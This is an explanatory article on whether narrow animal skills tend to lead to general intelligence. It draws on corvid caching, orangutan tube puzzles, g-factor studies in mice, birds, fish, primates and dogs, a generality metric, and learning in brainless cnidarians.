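# Whether general intelligence follows narrow intelligence: evidence from evolution, animal minds and computer experiments

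## What the question asks

Animals differ in how well they solve problems and in how many kinds of problem they can solve. Most have skills that fit one task, such as finding stored food or catching a certain prey. A few can handle tasks that none of their ancestors faced. Evolutionary biologists and comparative psychologists, who study how different species learn and reason, ask whether narrow skills tend to lead to this broader ability, and how often they have done so. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have recently begun to ask this too.

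A bird, an ape and an engineer show how wide the range is. Clark's nutcracker, a relative of the crows, buries pine seeds in autumn and lives on them through the winter. In a year with a heavy cone crop, a single bird hides 22,000 to 33,000 seeds in more than 7,000 places. Balda and Kamil report in *Linking Life Zones, Life History Traits, Ecology, and Spatial Cognition* that nutcrackers find seeds at about 80% of the spots they probe, many months later and sometimes through snow. In an experiment by Mendes, Hanus and Call, five orangutans faced a stranger problem, a peanut floating out of reach near the bottom of an upright tube. On the first trial, all five fetched water from a tap in their mouths and spat it into the tube until the nut rose. An engineer designing a dam doesn't have a beaver's inborn plan for one. She works from hydraulics, geology and the chemistry of concrete, most of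 which other people worked out before she was born.

### Narrow, general and human-level

Narrow competence is skill at one kind of problem that does not carry over to others. The nutcracker's memory comes close to a pure example. In one laboratory test, nutcrackers and three species of jay saw a red or green spot on a screen and later had to choose the colour they had not just seen. The four species did not differ significantly, and the nutcrackers were among the weaker performers. When the same birds then did the task with positions on the screen instead of colours, the nutcrackers were far ahead. Balda and Kamil conclude that general intelligence cannot explain the nutcracker's advantage, since a generally cleverer bird should have done better with colours too.

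That is good evidence, though it includes only one non-spatial task, which tested memory for colour. According to the review *Adding the neuro to cognition*, research on food-storing birds compared spatial memory across species and did not test whether the storers were smarter overall. Nutcrackers also do not do best on every spatial task. *A comparison of four corvid species* (Gould-Beierle, 2000) found that pinyon jays and scrub jays beat them in a room-sized maze. But the nutcracker's skill does extend from buried seeds to dots on a screen, so the "one kind of problem" it is good at is broader than finding food.

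General ability is the capacity to solve many different kinds of problem, including new ones, with shared mechanisms. Shared mechanisms matter because an animal with forty separate instincts could solve many kinds of problem but would fail at a new one. Archerfish, for instance, also spit water, to catch their prey. *Comparing the Performances of Apes (Gorilla gorilla, Pan troglodytes, Pongo pygmaeus)* describes most of that behaviour as hard-wired, with only details such as timing and direction open to change. The orangutans used a similar act for a purpose nobody had taught them.

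They might still have found the solution by chance, since the first tube was transparent and they could see each mouthful bring the nut closer. Sebastián-Enesco, Amezcua-Valmala and colleagues (2021), in *Raising the level*, therefore gave untrained orangutans a dry, opaque tube. One of them, Dahi, took 1,446 seconds to get the nut and spat four times, although he could see no change until the nut reached the opening. On later trials he needed 154 seconds on average. The second orangutan failed at first with both the opaque tube and a dry transparent one. He succeeded when given a tube in which the nut was already afloat, and then solved the dry transparent tube too. The third lost interest and left the study. In earlier work with the same opaque tube, none of 24 untrained chimpanzees solved it. Sebastián-Enesco and colleagues suggest that orangutans may have an advantage on this puzzle because,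 as infants, they explore with their mouths while their hands are busy clinging. Solving one puzzle is a sign of flexibility, but it takes many puzzles to establish generality. Psychologists measure generality with statistics such as the g factor, which captures how far individuals who do well on one cognitive test also do well on others.

Human-level intelligence is general ability sufficient for language, technology and cumulative culture, meaning knowledge that each generation inherits and adds to. This is a far higher standard than general ability alone. An orangutan may have a good deal of general ability but will never come close to building a dam. Writers on AI often treat general and human-level intelligence as the same thing. AI100's *SQ5. What are the prospects for more general artificial intelligence?*, part of a long-running study at Stanford, contrasts narrow AI, which excels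 at specific tasks, with general AI, which would have the flexibility and adaptability of human intelligence. By that definition, no ape, crow or octopus has general intelligence. Evolution has then produced it only once, though it may have done so several times by the lower standard.

### A honeybee and a chess program

Neither a honeybee nor a chess program is easy to classify as simply narrow or general. A bee builds comb without instruction, which looks like purely narrow competence. Yet bees also learn which flowers provide food, and *Hoarding titmice predominantly use Familiarity, and not Recollection, when remembering cache locations* (Smulders, Douglas and colleagues, 2023) lists them with macaques, crows and pigeons among the animals that appear to have some access to how reliable their own memories are, though it also cites an argument that this requires no very complex cognition.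 A chess program beats every human player but can do nothing else, so it has more skill than the bee, by any ordinary standard, but less generality.

Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, turned this distinction into a measurement. They sort problems by difficulty h and record ψ(h), the share of problems at each difficulty that an agent solves. Capability is the area under that curve:

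Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

Generality depends on the curve's shape. An agent that solves everything up to some difficulty and nothing beyond it is perfectly general at its level. An agent that solves some hard problems while it misses easy ones is not. With M = ∫ h ψ(h) dh, the spread of the curve is

S = √(2M − Ψ²)

and generality is 1/S. The smaller the spread, the more general the agent.

An invented example shows how two systems can have the same capability but different generality. Suppose a broad set of problems has difficulties from 0 to 100, and one problem in a hundred at every level is about chess. The chess program solves 1% of the problems at each level, which gives it a capability of 1 and a spread of about 9.9. An idealised bee that solves every problem up to difficulty 1 and none above also has a capability of 1, but its spread is zero and its generality is therefore infinite. Real bees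 fall well short of that, and real programs vary, so generality is a matter of degree and actual cases lie between these extremes.

Measurements by Hernández-Orallo and colleagues support the same conclusion. They compared 48 people with 12 computer programs on letter series, in which the solver works out a missing letter. Two programs built around arithmetic progressions reached high capability but were less general than most of the people, because they solved some difficult series that fitted their pattern but missed simple ones that did not. Among 496 people who solved mazes, capability and a normalised version of generality were almost uncorrelated (0.03). Both results are limited because each test covers a single type of puzzle, so "general" here means general over letter series or over mazes, and because an agent's score depends on how the researcher ranks problems by difficulty.

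If skill and generality can vary separately, there is no single path from narrow to general to human-level intelligence. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues against picturing machine progress as movement along one line, using the philosopher Schneider's idea of "savant" systems, which are superhuman in a few applications and far below human ability in others.

### A conditional probability

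In these terms, the question concerns P(G | N, C), the probability that general ability (G) appears within a stated time, given narrow competence (N) and certain conditions (C). These conditions might include a large brain, a long life or a changeable environment.

The answer depends on how each part of the expression is defined. If the bar for G is low enough, even the honeybee may qualify, but at human level only one living species does. C can also be too specific. If it includes every known feature of human ancestors, the probability will be near one but useless for any other animal.

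P(G | N) is easily confused with P(N | G). Animals with a claim to general ability also have narrow skills, so P(N | G) is close to one, but this does not determine P(G | N). Suppose that 1,000 groups of animals had some narrow competence and 5 of them went on to develop general ability. Every animal with general ability would then have narrow skills, but the chance that a group with narrow competence developed general ability would be 0.5%. An estimate of P(G | N) has to include the 995 groups that did not.

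### Per lineage, per planet, per run

People who agree on all of this can still misunderstand each other, because "how likely" has at least three meanings. It can mean the probability that one lineage, a line of descent from an ancestor to its living or extinct descendants, evolves general intelligence in the next million years. It can mean the probability that general intelligence evolves at least once on a whole planet. Or it can mean the probability that one run of a search process produces it. A search process generates candidates and keeps the better ones, as when a programmer lets a population of small programs evolve or trains a neural network from start to finish.

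A short formula connects lineage and planet. Let λ be the rate at which a single lineage makes the transition, m the number of lineages, and t the time. In a brief interval dt the probability that none of them makes it is about 1 − λm dt. Multiplying over the whole period gives exp(−λmt) for no origin at all, and so

P(at least one origin) = 1 − exp(−λmt)

If the rate is one origin per 1,000 million lineage-years, and 50 lineages have 20 million years each, then λmt equals 1 and the probability of at least one origin is 1 − exp(−1), or 63%. For any one lineage, λt is only 0.02 and the probability is about 2%. So a zoologist who says that almost every animal lineage stays narrow and an astronomer who expects general ability on most planets with animals like ours may both be right.

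Adding lineages raises the chance that a transition occurs at least once on the planet, but doesn't change the chance for any given lineage. With 500 lineages instead of 50, the chance of at least one origin rises above 99.99%, while the chance for a given lineage is still 2%. With 5 lineages, the planet's chance drops to under 10%. The expected wait for a first origin is 1/(λm), or 20 million years in the original example. For some transitions, the wait may be longer than a planet stays habitable. A necessary transition of that kind is called a hard step.

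The formula assumes that lineages succeed or fail independently and at the same constant rate. Real lineages share a climate, an atmosphere and much of their biology. Suppose that general ability requires a planet-wide condition found on only half of all planets, and that on those planets it arises at twice the rate assumed before. A given lineage on a planet picked at random still has a chance of about 2%. But the chance of at least one origin on that planet falls from 63% to 43%, because the lineages tend to fail together.

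In a run of a search process, m is the number of candidates and t is the number of generations or training steps. An experimenter can repeat a run a hundred times and count the successes, whereas Earth has only one history. But the experimenter also chooses the problems and decides what counts as success. The frequency of success per run cannot be used as a probability per planet until someone has worked out how much searching a run and a planet each involve, and under what conditions.

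### The family tree and its dates

To count how many times a trait evolved, biologists need to know how the groups that have it are related. The last common ancestor of two groups is the most recent ancestor they share. If both groups have a trait and that ancestor also had it, the simplest explanation is that the trait evolved once and both groups inherited it. If the ancestor lacked it, the trait evolved separately in each line, which biologists call convergent evolution.

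Seed-storing birds offer a small example of convergence. A nutcracker carries up to 95 pine seeds at a time in a pouch under its tongue, while a pinyon jay carries about 40 in an expandable oesophagus. Scrub jays, which are more closely related to the pinyon jay than nutcrackers are, have no such organ and carry three to five in the mouth and bill. Balda and Kamil describe the pinyon jay as converging on the nutcracker while diverging from its close relatives. The two birds use different organs for the same job, which suggests that they did not inherit the solution from a shared ancestor.

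Humans and chimpanzees last shared an ancestor roughly 6 to 7 million years ago. The last common ancestor of humans and birds lived about 320 million years ago and was an early land vertebrate, built something like a lizard. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived somewhere near 600 million years ago, though the date is very uncertain, and was probably a small worm-like sea animal with a simple nervous system. An ability that humans share with octopuses is therefore much more likely to have evolved twice than one they share with chimpanzees, which may have been inherited from their common ancestor.

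### Who asks

Biologists ask because the answer bears on how repeatable evolution is, and on whether life would produce similar minds if it started again. People searching for extraterrestrial intelligence want to know how likely human-level intelligence is to evolve on a given planet, since only a species with technology can send a radio signal. AI researchers are trying to understand a search process of their own, and some use evolution to predict what it will produce. Richard Ngo's list of open problems, *Technical AGI safety research outside AI*, includes the question of how strong the economic and technological pressures are towards very general systems rather than narrow ones. Erika Johnson of UC San Diego reports that four academics there argue in a *Nature* comment that artificial general intelligence has already arrived.

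Some disputes about AI depend directly on how human intelligence evolved. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, Ngo expects Eliezer Yudkowsky, another writer on AI risk, to hold that a system that memorises patterns must change sharply before it can reason reliably about new domains, and to offer human evolution as the main example. Ngo doubts this example, arguing that human and chimpanzee brains are very similar and that the two lineages split too recently for a major change in the underlying algorithms to be likely.

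## Whether animals have a general ability

To estimate how often narrow skill leads to general ability, researchers first need a way to tell which animals have general ability. They usually look for a g factor, which the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed in 1904 to explain why people who score well on one mental test tend to score well on very different ones. Researchers have looked for the same pattern in mice, monkeys, apes, dogs, birds and fish, and many report finding it. They often add that g explains about 40% of the variation in scores, much as it does in people. This similarity is less impressive than it sounds because of how the 40% figure is calculated.

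### From a battery of tests to a g factor

Suppose a researcher gives 50 birds five tests. One measures how fast a bird learns which colour marks food, another measures how well it remembers a place, and the other three test counting, self-control and unlearning an old habit. The researcher puts the scores on one scale, so that each test has an average of zero and a variance (a measure of how much the birds' scores differ) of one. She then calculates the correlation between the scores for each of the ten pairs of tests. A correlation of 1 means the scores on two tests rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means they have no such relation. If all ten correlations are positive, psychologists call the pattern a positive manifold.

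The last step is usually a principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the five scores that varies most among the birds. This sum is the first component, and a test's correlation with it is the test's loading. If every test has a positive loading and the component accounts for a large share of the total variance, the researcher reports a g factor.

The size of that share depends on the number of tests as well as on the correlations. Take k tests that all correlate with one another at r. The sum of the k scores has a variance of k + k(k − 1)r, which is one for each test plus r for each test paired with each other test. The squared weights in a component must add up to one, which here means dividing the variance by k. That leaves 1 + (k − 1)r out of a total of k, so

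share = (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

Five tests that correlate at 0.25 therefore give 40%, and five unrelated tests give 20%. A correlation of 0.25 is weak, since a bird's score on one test would account for about 6% of the variance in its score on another.

The share also falls as the battery grows, if the average correlation stays the same. Twenty tests that correlate at 0.25 give 29%. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* (Flaim and Blaisdell, 2024) reports that human intelligence tests typically include 11 to 17 measures, and that g still accounts for about half the variance. By the formula, that requires an average correlation of around 0.45. So a 40% share in a small battery of mouse tests can reflect weaker correlations than a 40% share in a larger battery of human tests.

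In real data, some pairs of tests correlate more strongly than others. This makes the first component larger than the formula gives, because the analysis puts most weight on the tests that correlate most strongly with the rest. For a published share, the average correlation can therefore be at most (k × share − 1) / (k − 1).

### Mice, birds and fish

Most of the animal figures come from short batteries of tests. Flaim and Blaisdell summarise a series of mouse experiments by Matzel and colleagues alongside their own work on pigeons. Ashton and colleagues (2018) tested wild Western Australian magpies, and Blackburn, Ashton and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the relationship between physical cognitive tasks and a social cognitive task*, tested the same population again with a different battery. Aellen, Burkart and Bshary (2022), in *No evidence for general intelligence in a fish*, tested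 cleaner fish, reef fish that eat parasites off larger fish.

| Animals | Individuals | Measures | First component | Share if measures were unrelated | Highest possible average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mice | several samples | 5 | 38–43% | 20% | 0.23–0.29 |
| Magpies, 2018 | 42 | 4 | 64.6% | 25% | 0.53 |
| Magpies, 2024 | 36 | 4 | 41.4% | 25% | 0.22 |
| Pigeons, without reaction time | 22 | 4 | 44–45% | 25% | 0.25–0.27 |
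| Cleaner fish | 69 | 3 | 38.5% | 33% | 0.08 |

The mice and the cleaner fish have almost the same percentage, yet Matzel's group reported a general factor and Aellen and colleagues reported none. Both readings are reasonable. Three unrelated tests would give 33%, so 38.5% is only slightly higher, and the fish's correlations were all close to zero. *Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice* gives the usual standard for a g factor as positive loadings on every task and more than 30% of the variance. Any three tests would meet the 30% requirement, even if they were unrelated.

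The mouse result is the most solid in the table because it held up over several experiments. Scores on the battery also rose with measures of working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. The main objection, made by Amici, Barney and colleagues (2012) in *A Modular Mind?*, is that mouse batteries described as diverse consist almost entirely of spatial tasks, and a factor drawn from five spatial tasks might reflect only spatial ability. Locurto and colleagues tested 60 mice on six cognitive measures and found three separate components with two tasks on each, though six measures were too few to identify the components.

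Ashton's magpies had a first component large enough to match human data, but his four tasks were all physical. Blackburn and colleagues later used new versions of two of them and added a counting task and a social one. The birds learned which of two shades marked a piece of cheese, remembered which of eight wells held food, chose between larger and smaller numbers of cheese strands, and looked for cheese after watching a person hide it. None of the six correlations between tasks was statistically significant. Blackburn and colleagues also shuffled the scores among the birds 10,000 times to see what chance would produce. The average loading on the first component in the real data was 0.61, just above the range of 0.01 to 0.58 that covered 95% of the shuffles.

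The watching task had a loading of only 0.29 on the first component and dominated a second one. Blackburn and colleagues take this as tentative support for separate physical and social abilities in magpies, but the evidence is weak. The second component had a variance of 1.02, barely above the variance of 1 that a single test unrelated to the rest would have. There was also only one social task, so we can't tell whether it stood apart because it was social. The memory scores were noisy too. The birds searched no better than at random after 24 and 48 hours, and clearly remembered the well only at 72 hours.

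The pigeon result depends on whether the analysis includes a test of pecking speed. Flaim and Blaisdell trained their birds to match pictures of animals with pictures of food, to switch between two colours when the reward switched, to remember a colour for up to eight seconds, and to peck quickly at a circle when it lit up. Their analysis of all the tasks produced two components that explained similar shares of the variance (36% and 32%), and neither had only positive loadings. Flaim and Blaisdell had reason to doubt the pecking task because they could not separate the time a pigeon took to decide from the time it took to move. When they left it out, every loading on the first component was positive.

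Even so, the memory task supplied two of the four remaining measures, and picture matching had a loading of only 0.16 to 0.25, so the remaining component mostly reflects remembering colours and switching between them. Age is a further complication, because the pigeons were 1 to 18 years old and the older birds scored lower on the component that picture matching dominated.

In *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* (2018), van Horik, Langley and colleagues measured how much the choice of tests matters. They gave 31 young pheasants nine tasks and found no significant factor across all nine. They then analysed all 84 possible sets of six tasks, and 14 of these produced a significant factor, which explained 28% to 35% of the variance. A researcher who had used only one of those 14 sets could have reported a g factor in pheasants. The 84 sets share most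 of their tasks, so they are not independent experiments, but they show how easily a short battery can mislead.

### The dispute over cleaner fish

Aellen and colleagues tested 80 wild female cleaner fish, a species that does unusually well in other experiments. These came from two sites with very different social environments, which should have made any general differences between individuals easier to see. The fish had to reverse a learned choice, swim around an obstacle to reach food, and pick plates by the number of squares on them. The researchers excluded a fourth task, tracking hidden objects, because the fish did no better than chance. They suggest that mammals and birds, whose brains are roughly ten times larger for their body size, may combine information in a way that fish do not.

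Woodley of Menie, Peñaherrera-Aguirre and Sarraf (2023), in *Do Cleaner Fish (Labroides dimidiatus) Have General Cognitive Ability?*, reanalysed the same data and reported a general factor after all. They averaged each fish's ranks across the tests, weighting the tests equally, and correlated each test with that average. All the correlations were positive. The factor explained 29.9% of the variance with three tests, and 19.3% when they added a fourth, in which a fish had to eat a less preferred food first to get more.

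The reanalysis does not support a general factor. Each test is part of the average, so the two will nearly always correlate positively. Unrelated tests would have given shares of 33% and 25%, and shares below those levels suggest that the correlations between tests were slightly negative on average. Woodley of Menie and colleagues also found no significant difference between the cleaner fish and 12 other kinds of animal, but the comparison did not account for the share that unrelated tests produce.

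Their warning against treating one species as typical of fish is better supported. Prentice and colleagues tested 80 Trinidadian guppies on colour learning, motor learning and reversal learning, and found evidence of a general factor (g). In a more recent experiment, *Cleaner wrasse failed in early testing stages of both visual and spatial working memory paradigms* (2025), researchers expected cleaner fish to perform mostly poorly because they seemed to lack g, and the results matched that expectation. This fits the idea that g and working memory go together, but it also fits the simpler explanation that the tasks did not suit the fish.

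### Monkeys, apes and dogs

Another weakness of principal component analysis is that it includes variation specific to a single test, such as luck on the day. Factor analysis uses only the variation that the tests share, and van Horik and colleagues argue that it is better suited to the search for g. Several studies of mammals have used factor analysis, so their percentages cannot be added directly to the table above.

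*General Intelligence in Another Primate* (Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues, 2009) describes a fairly broad battery of 11 tasks given to 22 cotton-top tamarins, which are small South American monkeys. All 11 tasks loaded positively on a general factor, with loadings from 0.25 to 0.54. Squaring a loading gives the share of a task's variance that the factor explains, so the factor explained 6% to 29% of the variance in individual tasks, and about 13% on average.

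The loadings make some sense. The highest was for a test of self-control, in which a monkey that had found food behind one barrier five times in a row had to go to another barrier where it had just seen the food placed. A test of grabbing a raisin on a swinging cable-tie, which takes little thought, had one of the lowest. When Banerjee and colleagues used the factor to predict which of two monkeys would do better on a task, they were right 64.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They point out that some tasks gave unreliable scores, which would lower the loadings.

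Amici and colleagues studied more animals and found less evidence of a general ability. They analysed 17 tasks for 99 individuals of seven species: chimpanzees, bonobos, orangutans, gorillas, spider monkeys, capuchins and long-tailed macaques. The tasks fell into four domains, including memory for hidden food and choosing a cloth or string that would pull food within reach. Differences between domains and between species each accounted for 17% of the variance, while differences between individuals accounted for very little. The data therefore show little sign that some apes and monkeys are generally cleverer than others of their own species.

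How strongly this counts against g depends on how well the tasks measured individual animals, and many measured them poorly. On several tasks an animal had only one to three trials. A chimpanzee choosing once among three cups has a one-in-three chance of being right by luck, and scores like that cannot correlate strongly with anything. Herrmann and colleagues, who tested chimpanzees on 15 kinds of physical and social problem, also found that one factor was not enough to explain the scores. The spatial tasks formed one group, and some of the physical and social tasks formed another.

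Dogs provide the best evidence so far for an arrangement between a single general ability and a set of unrelated ones. In *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition* (2024), Bognár, Turcsán and colleagues tested 129 dogs of many breeds. They dropped a pointing task because the same dogs' scores varied too much between sessions, and ended with five measures that shared some variance. A first factor explained 30% of the common variance. Persistence, problem solving and memory for hidden food formed one group, two measures of learning formed another, and the two groups correlated at 0.47.

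Old age could produce such a pattern by slowing dogs down on everything, so Bognár and colleagues removed its effect statistically, and the 30% fell only to 28%. They then used second tests of 72 dogs to compare three models: two separate abilities, one general ability, and two abilities with a general one above them. The third model fitted best, but with only two groups of tasks, its general factor contains no more information than the correlation between the groups. Adding a third and fourth group would make the test much stronger.

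### How strong the correlations are

Percentages depend heavily on the battery, so it helps to look at the correlations themselves. In *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020) collected 555 correlations between cognitive tasks from studies of many species. The average was 0.185 (95% confidence interval 0.087 to 0.287). They call this relatively weak support for general intelligence and say that careless use of component analysis has made the support look stronger.

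Their result conflicts less with the earlier literature than it appears to. For five tests, the formula converts a correlation of 0.185 into a first component that explains 35% of the variance, and the ends of the interval give 27% and 43%. The critics and the enthusiasts have found roughly the same correlations and described them differently. According to Aellen and colleagues, the reanalysis still gave significantly positive correlations for all four mammal species and five of the seven bird species it covered. These correlations need explaining, but on average they are well under half as strong as in people.

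Part of that gap may come from poor measurement. Woodley of Menie and colleagues stress that unreliable tests make correlations look smaller than they are. If ρ is the true correlation between two abilities, and each test has a reliability between 0 and 1, then

observed correlation = ρ × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

If two tasks each have a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.37 between them would be measured as 0.185. Low reliability is quite plausible here. Van Horik and colleagues gave their pheasants the same colour problems twice, with new colours the second time, and found little consistency even between such similar tasks.

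However, better tests would not necessarily reveal a strong g. *Great ape cognition is structured by stable cognitive abilities and predicted by developmental conditions* (2023) points out that most animal studies never establish how precise their tasks are, so a low correlation between tasks could reflect noise or a real lack of shared abilities. Researchers can measure that precision by testing the same animals repeatedly on the same tasks, but this is slow and expensive.

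### Other causes of a positive correlation

An animal might do well on every test for reasons that have little to do with intelligence. A hungry bird works harder for cheese, and a bold one approaches strange objects sooner. To check for both, Blackburn and colleagues weighed their magpies, recorded how they foraged and timed how long they took to approach each task. None of these measures predicted performance. Few studies of wild animals check this thoroughly, and many test only the animals that choose to take part. Van Horik's group hatched 200 pheasants, but only 31 took part in every trial, and those 31 may well have been unusually bold or hungry.

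Associative learning is harder to rule out as the explanation for a general factor. In nearly every test in these batteries, an animal gets food by learning which sight, place or action leads to it. An animal that learns such associations quickly will do well on tests of colour, place and reversal. Van Horik and colleagues therefore warn that a factor may reflect associative learning, even when the tests are labelled as measuring different abilities. Whether this counts against a general ability depends partly on definition, since associative learning is itself a shared mechanism that works on many kinds of problem. But a general ability of this kind would be much more common and less remarkable than the word "intelligence" suggests.

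Differences in health could produce correlations between abilities that share no mental mechanism. If an animal had forty separate instincts, and poor food in infancy or many harmful mutations left its nerves slightly slow, all forty would suffer a little. A researcher comparing it with healthier animals would then find positive correlations among all forty instincts. Banerjee and colleagues accept this possibility. They argue that a general factor is compatible with a mind made of specialised parts, because the factor describes differences between individuals rather than how each mind works.

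Godfrey Thomson proposed another explanation in 1916. He showed that tests correlate if each draws on many small processes and some of those processes are shared. Suppose a brain has 100 independent processes and each test uses a random 25 of them. Two tests then share 6.25 processes on average, a quarter of what each one uses, so they correlate at about 0.25. The first component of five such tests would explain around 40% of the variance, the same figure as in the mouse studies, although no process in this brain takes part in everything.

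Aellen and colleagues think their results from cleaner fish address some of these doubts. They argue that if g were an automatic by-product of how brains are built, it would have appeared in the fish too. This is some evidence against the claim that every brain must produce g, but it does little to show which explanation is right for mice or magpies, which do have positive correlations.

### What would turn a factor into an ability

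Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik made the fullest case for general intelligence in mammals in *The Evolution of General Intelligence* (2017). They reviewed studies of rodents and primates and found the evidence consistent with general intelligence in both. They saw no conflict between general intelligence and specialised skills, partly because an animal can acquire a skill through general learning. But they insisted that researchers validate a statistical factor before counting it as an ability, and thought this was most needed in primates.

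Validating the factor means checking it against measures outside the original battery. If g is a real ability, animals with high scores should also do well on new problems that call for reasoning and on tests of executive functions (working memory, self-control and switching between rules). The factor should still appear when different tasks are used, and it should correlate in sensible ways with brain measurements and with flexible behaviour in everyday life.

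Mice come closest to meeting these demands because of the link with working memory. The magpie factor held up less well when the tasks changed. In the wild, Ashton and colleagues found that magpies' cognitive performance was linked to group size and affected fitness, but Isden and colleagues found no relation between performance and mating success in male spotted bowerbirds, even though the first component explained 44% of the variance in performance. Even a clear link with survival would not rule out the health explanation, since healthy animals should both learn well and live longer.

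### One mind and a population

All of these studies concern how individuals differ, not how many kinds of problem one individual can solve. A g factor describes a population. If every member of a species had the same wide-ranging ability, their scores would not vary, so no test would correlate with any other and the species would have no g factor.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues designed their generality metric to avoid this problem, since it needs only one individual's results, sorted by difficulty.

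Two imaginary flocks, both given problems with difficulties from 0 to 10, show how a g factor differs from generality. Every bird in the first flock solves all the problems up to difficulty 4 and none above. Each has a capability of 4 and a spread of zero, so each is perfectly general for its level, but the flock has no g factor because its birds don't differ. In the second flock, each bird knows tricks that work on a fixed share of the problems in every test, regardless of difficulty. One bird solves 30%, another 40% and another 50%. Birds that do better on one test do better on all of them, and the first component explains 100% of the variance. Yet these birds are less general than those in the first flock. The middle one, which also has a capability of 4, has a spread of 10 × √(0.4 × 0.6), or about 4.9, and a generality of only 0.2.

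Sorting tasks by difficulty can also change which agent looks more general. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compare two agents that each average 0.625 on six tasks. The first looks more general because it has some success on every task, while the second fails two completely. But those two tasks are hard, and the second agent is reliable on easy problems. The first makes mistakes at every level of difficulty because it cannot handle one kind of problem, which appears in all six tasks.

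Real data also show that individuals can be general without a strong general factor across the group. Among the 496 people who solved mazes for Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, no single factor explained more than about 12% of the variance, yet some individuals were very general by the new metric. The researchers also applied the metric to ten rats that had to pick out a new smell from those they had already met, with up to 71 to remember. Most of the rats scored low on generality because their success depended little on the number of smells to remember.

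To compare a nutcracker with an orangutan in this way, a researcher would need a common scale of difficulty for problems as different as recovering seeds and raising a peanut in a tube. They could measure a problem's difficulty by how many other animals fail it, but the ranking would then depend on which animals the researcher tested.

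## Which comes first, narrow skill or general ability

In the conditional probability P(G | N, C), narrow competence is the starting point, so an animal begins with some fixed skills and may or may not develop broader ability. Burkart and colleagues suggest, consistent with this order, that the first vertebrates may have had only a small set of modules, mental mechanisms that each deal with one kind of problem. But experiments on very simple animals, some with no brain, make this order doubtful.

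Researchers have proposed three accounts of which came first. In the narrow-first account, circuits that evolved for one task were later used for others, until some animals could handle many kinds of problem. If so, the simplest nervous systems should produce little more than fixed reactions, and the brain regions behind new abilities should show traces of an older function. In the general-first account, a broad ability to learn is ancient and produces many specialised skills. Nearly every group of animals should then be able to learn, and an adult's skills should depend heavily on its early experience. In the joint-growth account, narrow skills and general ability developed together because each made the other more useful, so outstanding specialists should also be unusually flexible.

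### Learning without a brain

The main evidence for a general-first account comes from associative learning, in which an animal learns that one thing goes with another. In classical conditioning, a dog that hears a buzzer before each meal begins to salivate at the buzzer. In operant conditioning, a rat presses a lever, gets food and presses it again. Simpler kinds of learning involve a single stimulus. In habituation, an animal stops reacting to a harmless touch, and in sensitisation it reacts more strongly than before. Barron, Halina and Klein point out in *Transitions in cognitive evolution* (2023) that even *Stentor*, a single-celled organism, can habituate. Associative learning is a more plausible basis for general ability, because the same process can link a sound with food or a colour with danger.

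Until recently, good evidence for associative learning came only from bilaterians, the large group that includes vertebrates, insects, molluscs, worms and starfish. Jellyfish, corals and sea anemones belong to the cnidarians, the closest relatives of the bilaterians, and most have only a diffuse net of nerve cells. *What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution* found only one report of associative learning in a cnidarian, a sea anemone, and later work had failed to replicate the result.

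Botton-Amiot, Martinez and Sprecher (2023), in *Associative learning in the cnidarian Nematostella vectensis*, tried again with a different sea anemone and better controls. They switched on a light 20 times in 50 minutes, each time with a mild electric shock that made the animals pull in their tentacles. Ten minutes later they switched on the light alone, and 72% of the 36 animals retracted. Among another 36 that had received the same lights and shocks at different times, 30% retracted. The figures were 11% for animals that had received only lights and 8% for those that had received only shocks. The first two groups differed only in timing, so general jumpiness cannot explain the gap between them. In further experiments, software measured each animal's length and counted only contractions of more than 10%, and the corresponding rates for the first two groups were 49% and 24%.

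Caribbean box jellyfish, which are about a centimetre across, have a more complicated problem. They must hunt tiny crustaceans among mangrove roots without hitting the roots, which can damage their soft bodies. The University of Copenhagen's *Jellyfish are smarter than you think* (2023) explains that the jellyfish judge the distance to a root by how dark it looks against the water. Rain, algae and waves change this contrast from day to day, so a fixed rule would often fail.

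Bielecki, Garm and colleagues put 12 of these jellyfish in a round tank with pale grey stripes on the wall, which would look like distant roots. At first the animals bumped into the wall 1.8 times a minute, according to Science News' *These brainless jellyfish use their eyes and bundles of nerves to learn*. About seven minutes later, they bumped into it 0.78 times a minute and kept an average of 3.6 centimetres away, up from 2.5. The researchers then removed some of the jellyfish's rhopalia, small stalks that each carry six eyes and about 1,000 nerve cells. They showed these stalks pale bars and gave them a weak electric pulse in place of a collision. The stalks had not responded to the bars before, but afterwards they sent the signals that normally make a jellyfish swerve.

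The neurobiologist Björn Brembs told Science News that he would like more jellyfish tested, because 12 is a small number and their performance varied. The sea anemone experiment had more animals. It is also a clearer case of learning without a brain, because a jellyfish's rhopalium is itself a small nerve centre.

These results don't show how many times associative learning evolved. The common ancestor of cnidarians and bilaterians may have had it, in which case nearly all animals inherited it from a single origin. Botton-Amiot and colleagues also consider it possible that cnidarians evolved it separately, with different mechanisms. Several separate origins would be much better evidence that associative learning was likely to evolve than a single origin, however many species inherited it. Either way, the ancestors of nutcrackers, bats and honeybees could almost certainly learn by association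 long before they acquired the skills that make these animals remarkable.

### From simple to open-ended learning

A sea anemone that learns to link a light with a shock still cannot learn about most of its surroundings. Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka call a much more powerful form of this learning "unlimited associative learning". *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness* (Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka, 2020) lists five features that distinguish it.

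A young bird that gets stung by a wasp can illustrate all five. The bird can learn about a compound of features, so that it avoids things that are both striped and buzzing but still eats striped caterpillars and buzzing flies. It can learn about an insect that none of its ancestors met. If wasps gather around a certain smell, the bird may start to avoid the smell too, a chain of learning that psychologists call second-order conditioning. It can connect a cue with a consequence that comes after the cue has gone, which is called trace conditioning. It can also quickly revise what it has learned if something good turns bad or something bad turns good.

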